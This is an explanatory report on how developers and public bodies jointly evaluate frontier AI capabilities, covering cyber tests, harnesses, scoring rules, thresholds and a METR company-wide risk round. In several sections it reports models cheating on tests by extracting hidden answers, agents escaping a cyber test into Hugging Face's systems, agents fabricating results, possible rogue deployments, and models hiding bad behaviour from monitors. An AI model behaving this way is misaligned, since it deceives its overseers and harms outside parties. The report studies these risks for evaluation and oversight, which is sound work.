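# Joint recurring evaluation of frontier AI capabilities by developers and public bodies

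## What a joint recurring evaluation regime is

A joint recurring evaluation regime is a standing arrangement under which AI companies, public bodies and outside testing organisations repeatedly measure the same capabilities of AI models, using methods they have agreed on. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and focuses on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Each complete run of the tests, from scoping to report, is called a round. Several arrangements running in 2026 provide parts of such a regime. A complete regime would let readers compare results across rounds and companies and know what the differences mean.

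### One evaluation, step by step

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators distinguish it from a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, and from safeguard testing, in which people try to get around the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which a model plays the attacker. The model has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026, took over the network in three of ten attempts.

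A model's name does not fully identify what evaluators tested. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) two of them. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint took over the network in six out of ten attempts.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it attack a simulated network, evaluators wrap it in software called a harness. The harness gives the model its goal. The model then writes a command, the harness runs it on a machine inside that network and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. The harness also determines how much of the attempt the model can look back on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that, once the record of the attempt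 passes 130,000 tokens, replaces the earlier part with a summary written by the model. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. They can rewrite the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts, get around safeguards, train the model further on similar tasks or let it work for longer. Each attempt on "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so UK AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced a better score. McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and found that larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and that newer models usually got further with the larger budgets. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model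 or too little elicitation. A score can also overstate a model's ability if evaluators tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so UK AISI's staff keep separate tasks for tuning and scoring, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

Scoring turns the record of an attempt into a result, and these attempts could be scored by the number of steps completed or by whether the model took over the network. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent, but finished the whole attack in only 30 per cent of its attempts. The step count is more useful for tracking progress between generations, since Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps but never took over the network. The takeover rate is more useful for judging whether an attack would succeed, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of it. If the attempts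 are independent, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 per cent (a 95 per cent interval by Wilson's method), and the newer checkpoint's six in ten with 31 to 83 per cent. The intervals overlap, so these takeovers alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. Its success on a second simulated network, which the older one could not finish, is further evidence that it is.

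Nobody has to act on a score until someone ties it to an action. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or public body must act, for instance by restricting access to the model. Suppose a company had promised to hold back any model that takes over "The Last Ones" in at least half of its attempts. The older checkpoint would fall below that threshold and the newer one above it, though both have the same product name. UK AISI says it aims to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and to fix in advance which results count as crossing it. Interpreting the results would still require judgment. The simulated network, for example, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly protected networks that the attacker has already entered.

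### Who tests, and when

Developers test their own models first. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes internal teams that check whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, whether the countermeasures are good enough.

An independent evaluator is an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs, such as the non-profits METR and SecureBio. It may re-run the developer's tests, review the developer's reasoning, apply its own methods, or contribute expertise the developer lacks. Auditing is broader than evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term to mean that outsiders with secure access to confidential information check a company's practices and safety claims as well as its systems.

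Public bodies are government institutes, agencies and regulators, such as UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office. They can draw on national security information about real attackers, which companies may not have.

An evaluator needs more than separate ownership to be independent of a developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says evaluators should be able to judge and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computers, run and repeat the tests themselves, and continue this work over time. Even a public body can fall short of that standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In its 2025 exercise on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on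 their own, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran a model, so it is unclear whether it could have repeated the test alone.

When testing happens matters as much as who does it. A one-off evaluation, like the study by McFadyen and colleagues, measures capabilities at a single point in time. Testing before each release gives results to the people who decide on the release, but it has to be done quickly. SecureBio agreed on five working days to test OpenAI's Astra model and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 or more are often necessary. UK AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for automated tests alone, including reporting, and several weeks for the deepest tier, which involved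 expert attackers and sometimes trials with human volunteers, so by that standard four working days are enough for little more than a quick automated screen.

Testing on a schedule means that measurement does not depend on when developers release models. Models change between releases, as the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview did, and people outside the developer find new ways to use old ones. Repeated tests also show how fast capabilities are changing, which a single test cannot. UK AISI tracks the time horizon of the best models on a set of cyber tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80 per cent. In November 2025 UK AISI staff estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 their estimate had dropped to 4.7 months, and the next two models they reported on exceeded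 both trends.

### Why neither side can do it alone

Developers publish many results of their own, but each decides which tests to run, how to score them and when to publish.

System cards, the documents that accompany a new model, can give little detail about how the company obtained its figures, NPR found. If one company reports a cyber score at 2.5 million tokens per task and its rival reports one at 100 million, a reader cannot tell whose model is more capable, even if both figures are accurate. Public test questions can also end up in a model's training data, even by accident, and the model then scores well on questions it has already seen. To address this, the US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent, launched a programme in 2026 that keeps the test data hidden from the models, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

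The moment of publication may be the hardest of the three for outsiders to correct, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could take over a large part of AI research inside a company without any outsider noticing. They describe the indicators that companies voluntarily share as incomplete and uneven. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

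A government that wanted to do all the testing itself would still need developers to supply the models. UK AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic supplied the checkpoints. The publicly sold product is a poor substitute because its safeguards make it refuse many of the tasks, so the tester ends up measuring refusals. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 provide for versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The government would also need computing power. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" can use a billion tokens for a single model. UK AISI's 71 smaller hacking tasks, at five attempts each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could add nearly 18 billion more, though an attempt stops early when the model succeeds.

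Qualified evaluators are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers' internal teams know their own systems best. NPR cites an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work outside the companies, and qualified specialists have often worked alongside the people they would be checking. This leaves the developers in a strong position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that they hold all the bargaining power, and METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The case for a regime rests largely on this dependence, because if the parties agree on access, methods and publication in advance, an evaluator does not have to negotiate them in the week before a launch.

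### The four features

A joint regime first needs shared definitions, because results for differently defined abilities cannot be compared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to write down, before any testing, exactly which ability they mean to measure and what they leave out. It also advises that scoring should be identical for every model in a comparison, but that prompts may differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Agreement on such points is recent, and in January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

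Parties can share definitions and still get wrong numbers, so a regime also needs calibration, which means estimating how far a measurement departs from an independent reference measurement and then correcting or qualifying it. UK AISI did something like this when it compared its doubling time of 4.7 months with the 4.2 months it derived from METR's figures on software tasks. The match is encouraging, but it covers only the growth rate. The time horizon at time *t* can be written as H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time and H₀ the starting level. The two groups could agree exactly on T and still differ tenfold in H₀, and so disagree about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is defined by level.

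The third feature is shared costs. If every evaluator builds its own tasks and pays for its own computing, the field pays several times over for results that are not comparable. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, as they fund standards laboratories, and protect it by law from the companies being tested. The costs could also be split in other ways.

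Finally, the institutions have to last, because tests must be replaced as models improve. In UK AISI's cyber series, only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models solve almost all of them, so someone has to build harder ones and connect the new results to the old. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that evaluation should be a continuing function, with tests that evaluators renew faster than developers can optimise for them. It judges present efforts fragmented and short of resources.

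### From 2023 to late 2026

The UK's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began building an evaluation team in November 2023. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched that November. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

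In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This and similar incidents at Anthropic strengthened the demand for outside evaluation. In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers call the access far narrower than Altman promised.

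## Agreeing on what is measured

A shared definition must specify the capability, the tasks that represent it, the unit under test, the test conditions, the scoring rule and the threshold. Each choice limits the next, and changing any of them can change the final number even if the model stays the same.

### From a capability to a threshold

Evaluators first define the ability by stating who is attacking, what they are attacking and how much help they have. "Taking over a small company network without human help, starting from one machine inside it" is narrow enough to test, while "hacking" is too broad. The narrower definition also makes clear that getting into the network is a separate ability. Evaluators then choose tasks to represent the ability, but success on those tasks may not show that a model has it. For example, a model that finds flaws in short test programs may still fail to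 find its way through a network of many machines.

The unit is what gets scored, which may be a single checkpoint, a product with its harness and safeguards, or everything a company runs. The test conditions are the harness, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the safeguard settings. The scoring rule has to cover awkward cases, such as attempts where the model cheats. The threshold applies to the resulting score.

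Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 illustrate how much safeguards can affect a score. The company gave the model five attempts at each of the 10 multistage cyber challenges in CyScenarioBench. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the settings for verified defenders, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under the settings for authorised simulated attacks, they blocked none and the model succeeded 34 times. The same model scores 0, 8 or 68 per cent, depending on the settings. The lowest figure describes what an ordinary customer can do with the product, and the highest is the best guide to what the model can do. Leaving out the blocked attempts would not help, because the model would then score 100 per cent under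 the defenders' settings, based on only four attempts.

### How the scoring rule changes a result

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers from the same data. The model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR fits an S-shaped curve to results of this kind:

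p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. A strong model completes most of the short tasks, so its results on the long ones largely determine h.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but the interval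 widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. It is also far longer than any task in the test, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the tasks measured. If the model had not cheated, those attempts would each have either succeeded or failed, so 11.3 and 270 hours roughly bracket the estimate that honest attempts would have produced. Discarding the cheating attempts biases the estimate if models cheat mostly on tasks they could not otherwise solve.

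The right rule depends on the capability being measured. A stolen answer is poor evidence that a model can do software engineering, so METR's usual rule suits tests of that skill. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model can find weaknesses in its surroundings would count stealing the answer as a success. Evaluators would also need to agree on prompts and the exact wording of instructions, since METR believes that both affect how often models cheat.

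METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own scores.

### How the harness changes a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the model on the same games, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the developer's memory features to preserve the model's hidden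 reasoning between requests and condense the record when it becomes long.

OpenAI had complained about the simpler arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the whole exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and its output fell to about a sixth of the previous amount. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

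The harness also changes how much other conditions matter. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed it. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. The parties to a regime therefore cannot study each condition separately and add up the effects. The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, because Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 per cent at the "high" setting, two steps lower.

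Readers soon compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which the outlet had itself published without the necessary caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Using that harness for both models reduces Astra's lead from about 92 percentage points to about 55, which is still very large.

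ARC-AGI-3 scores are also easy to misread, because they reflect how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. ARC Prize has decided to publish clearly labelled results from both harnesses. This suits a joint evaluation regime better than choosing one, because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to what a customer or an attacker could get from the model.

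### Cyber thresholds compared

Thresholds are harder to compare than scores because many contain no number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains High and Critical levels, which correspond closely to Tiers 2 and 3 in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

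Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not for cyber attacks. Anthropic covers cyber risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with its own tiers. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records an older Anthropic definition and Google DeepMind's wording as of February 2026.

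| Framework | Level | What the model must do or cause | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High (Tier 2) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities, so that attackers can scale up | How hard a "reasonably hardened" target is |
| OpenAI | Critical (Tier 3) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general goal | How many systems are "many"; what is "novel" |
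| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | None for cyber | Not applicable: the cyber tiers are in the compliance framework | How those tiers relate to the policy's other thresholds |
| Anthropic, older wording in the Frontier Model Forum comparison | Cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | How much enhancement is "significant" |
| Google DeepMind, in the Frontier Model Forum comparison | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | How to estimate the harm |
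| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence, a risk category | Enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering barriers for attackers | The level itself, because developers set their own tiers |

A model that reaches OpenAI's Critical level would almost certainly also reach High and meet Anthropic's older definition, since exploiting unknown flaws without human help is a form of automated attack. But a model that made expert attackers much faster, while still needing them, could meet Anthropic's older definition without reaching either OpenAI level. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High level because AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates their work.

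Converting Google DeepMind's level into a test result requires further assumptions, because expected harm depends on who can use the model and how quickly defenders repair their systems, as well as on what the model can do. The EU category cannot be converted into a company's threshold, because it names a kind of risk and leaves the levels to developers. One company's "Tier 2" may not match another's. Governments may also keep a threshold secret, and the United States classifies its threshold for a "covered frontier model".

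The companies agree more on which dangers matter than on how large they must be. The Frontier Model Forum found that most frameworks cover help for unskilled attackers and fully automated attacks, and that nearly every company treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major marker. It also found that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant" and "hardened". Two members, Amazon and Meta, give more concrete definitions. Amazon describes the attacker as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work, while Meta describes the target as a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication. An evaluator could recruit such a person and build such a network, so these details are a better starting point for a shared threshold than general adjectives.

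A shared threshold also needs a standard of evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the model met it. "Ruled out", "not ruled out" and "reached" are different findings, and companies with identical thresholds would behave differently if they acted on different ones. OpenAI's governance framework allows the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and leaves the final decision to a judgement based on all the evidence.

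That judgement is hard to check from published results. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The numbers are evidence of considerable skill, but they do not separate the model's contribution from that of the researchers who used it. They therefore do not by themselves establish that the model can work without human help, which the Critical level requires.

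Any comparison also needs a date, because developers revise their policies. Anthropic's version list, together with version 3.4 itself, gives five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The test version also matters, since a revised test may produce scores on a different scale.

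### Three ways to assess a capability

Companies use several methods to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes relative capability assessments, bottleneck assessments and threat simulations.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already examined. The developer can accept the new model if it is generally weaker than one that was safe without safeguards. The developer can also accept it if it is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe, provided that the new model gets similar safeguards. This method is comparatively quick because it relies largely on automated benchmarks. However, it cannot clear a model that surpasses all its predecessors, and it can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating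 a computer, that existing benchmarks do not cover. It also requires testing both models under the same conditions, which the ARC-AGI-3 scores show is difficult.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify a skill that most would-be attackers lack. For example, if novices fail to make a biological weapon mainly because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether the model can supply those skills. If it cannot, the developer can argue that the obstacle remains even if many people have access to the model. This argument depends on the experts being right about what stops attackers.

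A threat simulation reproduces much of an attack from start to finish, so evaluators don't have to decide in advance which skill is decisive. They might give novices a harmless version of the main steps, let only some of them use the model, and compare how often each group succeeds. The difference is an estimate of how much the model helps, and evaluators can use the same design to test whether safeguards reduce that help. These studies need more time and people than a benchmark does.

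Developers can move from the quick methods to the slow ones as a model becomes harder to clear for release. The Forum notes, however, that they often run several at once and that the line between bottleneck assessments and simulations is blurred. The UK AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks resemble bottleneck assessments, while its 32-step attack on a company network is closer to a threat simulation. A regime should record which method produced each result, because "no more capable than last year's model" and "unable to help a novice complete the attack" are different findings, even though either can lead a developer to release a model.

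### Model, system or company

The simplest unit to measure is the model, meaning one checkpoint, which evaluators can identify exactly and test again later. But on tasks where a model has to act, it can do so only through a harness, so every result is for the model in a particular system. OpenAI argues that evaluators should test with the settings it uses in its own products, because those settings best match real use.

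That is a sound argument for measuring what customers experience, but it is weaker for safety thresholds, because attackers can build their own harnesses and may find better ones. OpenAI accounts for this in its governance framework by treating the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound. The best unit for comparing capabilities is therefore a fully described system, meaning a named checkpoint in a named harness with a stated safeguard setting. Testing the same checkpoint in both a common harness and the developer's own helps separate differences between models from differences between harnesses.

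Some risks can only be sensibly assessed across a whole company. Under Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. An evaluator can't measure that rate by testing one checkpoint and would need records of progress over several generations of models, as well as information about staff and computing power.

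Concealment poses a similar problem. METR warns that if future models show less bad behaviour, they may merely have learned to hide it, and that testers cannot tell without deep access to a developer's internal systems. Some company-wide reporting already exists. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on the risks of its public models and some internal ones, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers several models together, including unreleased ones. Such reports can reveal risks that assessments of individual releases miss, but they are less useful for comparing companies, because each company has its own mix of models and internal uses. A regime therefore needs results for individual systems to make comparisons, and company-wide reports to cover internal automation and similar risks.

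### How much to standardise

The strongest reason to delay common standards is that today's tests are immature. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI to learn a game, and it tested about 500 members of the public to establish a baseline. Astra, run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is still useful, but a permanent standard based on ARC Prize's expectation would have been mistaken.

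Standards can also narrow what evaluators look for. If a team spends its few days before a release on required evaluations, it has less time to investigate strange behavior by the model. Anthropic makes a related case for flexibility in its policy, saying it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum regards its three methods as a snapshot and would accept any other method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety.

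Anthropic acknowledges that, with flexibility, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. Standardising less would answer the case for delay. Developers and evaluators would report every link of the definition chain in the same form and run a small common core of tests in the same way, but would remain free to design everything else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similar approach to policy in general, proposing that governments adopt safeguards on which there is consensus now and strengthen the rules as they learn.

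This reply is convincing for reporting, because evaluators can use a common form and still choose what to test. A harness label beside each score would have shown that the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol was faulty. The common core of tasks is riskier, because developers will have a reason to optimise for it. Evaluators would have to keep it small and renew its tasks.

The core should also start where definitions are most settled. Evaluators can already build a network and observe whether a model takes it over. By contrast, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and says most of its tiers for loss of control may change. A common test for those risks would probably be premature, but a common reporting form would still help readers see how companies' approaches differ.

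### A specimen definition sheet

A definition sheet puts the whole chain on one page before testing starts. The example here covers the takeover of a small company network. Its task and token budget follow the UK institute's simulated network, and the other choices, including the threshold, are illustrative. No public body or developer has adopted this example.

The number of attempts limits how precisely a success rate can be compared with a threshold. If the threshold is one half, the 95 per cent interval from n independent attempts (by Wilson's method) excludes it only when the observed rate differs from it by more than 0.98/√n. For ten attempts that margin is 31 percentage points, so only a result of at most one success or at least nine would place the rate below or above the threshold. The results for the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, three and six successes, would both be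 inconclusive. Forty attempts would reduce the margin to 15.5 points but use up to four billion tokens per series.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Taking over a small company network without human help, starting from one machine inside it |
| Not covered | Gaining the first access; avoiding active defenders; damaging physical equipment |
| Task | A simulated network requiring 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert; developers do not see the layout |
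| Type of assessment | Threat simulation, without human participants |
| Unit | One named checkpoint in one named harness |
| Harness and tools | A common harness with a command line and standard security tools; a separate series uses the developer's own harness |
| Elicitation | Evaluators tune prompts on other networks, then leave them unchanged |
| Budget and attempts | 100 million tokens per attempt; 40 independent attempts, all reported |
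| Safeguards | Off for the main series; a separate series uses the public product's settings and reports the number of blocked attempts |
| Success | Control of the whole network by permitted means; evaluators also report the average number of steps completed |
| Cheating | Evaluators stop any attempt that leaves the simulation; they count cheating as failure in the main figure and publish a second figure that counts it as success |
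| Threshold | A success rate of one half in either harness with safeguards off |
| Finding for each series | 27 or more successes: reached. 13 or fewer: ruled out for this task and harness. 14 to 26: not ruled out. If the two treatments of cheating lead to different findings: not ruled out |
| Consequence | The developer treats "not ruled out" in either series as "reached" until further tests settle the matter |
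| Version | Version number and date of the sheet, task, harness and scoring software |

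## How one round across several developers runs

The closest existing example of a round across several developers is the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could escape human control. That depends on how each company uses and monitors its models as well as on what the models can do, so the exercise needed more than tests.

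### From plan to publication

In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR proposed to assess each company "as an entity", repeat the assessments periodically and combine them into public reports on the whole industry. Until then, it had mostly evaluated single models or reviewed one company's account of its own risks.

Companies joined voluntarily, and METR let any company leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. The agreements gave companies no right to approve the final report, although METR had accepted such a right in some earlier evaluations.

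The assessment covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The central question was whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

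Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). METR also asked for non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

Some conclusions needed both the tests and the private information. For example, a company that monitors its agents by reading their reasoning needs to know whether they can reason at length without writing anything down. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), information about the models' architecture indicated that long chains of reasoning had to pass through the written text, and METR measured how the models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

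METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft of the public report to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor changes in response to their comments. The public report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended.

### What METR tested and found

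METR's usual tasks were becoming too easy for the models. Most of the tasks used to measure its original time horizon take skilled people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. For the capability part of the round, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to imitate sunlight.

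The agents did best on projects where progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding existing software, looking for security flaws or making a program run faster. METR found that on such projects they could complete work that would take human experts days or weeks. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and agents completed some tasks that would take a person weeks.

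The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A model that can do weeks of programming may therefore fail at a research project of the same length. The agents had also cheated on some of the long tasks they appeared to complete. Cheating later made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon so uncertain too.

Cheating also counted as evidence about motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report covers 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its users' intentions, for instance by making up results. METR collected them from public documents such as system cards, from the companies' private accounts and from its own tests.

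METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have kept it running if the company had made a determined effort to shut it down.

Internal models matter to such a judgement because they can be well ahead of public ones. METR's later investigation at Anthropic gives an idea of the gap at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that the internal models make a general acceleration hard to deny. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)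 If that is right, a round limited to public models could misjudge both how capable AI currently is and how fast it is improving.

### A survey of technical workers

Capability tests show which tasks agents can finish, but not how much agents help the people who work with them. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about this between February and April 2026. The survey was separate from the risk report and did not aim to sample the four companies' staff. Respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers.

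METR distinguished gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI, but this adds little value if the project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

One of these questions asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. The third asked about the fraction of the value, and METR worded it so that the answers would mirror those about months. The two sets of answers differed noticeably, so questions meant to be equivalent can produce different estimates. On one measure of value, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March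 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

These figures are best treated as rough, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and heavy users of AI may have been more willing to answer. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, developers overestimated the effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

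METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys, define value carefully and ask managers about their teams. Such surveys could serve as a rough check on developers' own productivity figures.

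### Why assess companies, and why on a schedule

In a model-based assessment, evaluators examine one model, usually around its release. A company-based assessment covers everything inside the company that is relevant to a risk during a given period. The company-based approach suits the danger METR was studying, which can arise before any release, when a company uses a new model on its own code and computers.

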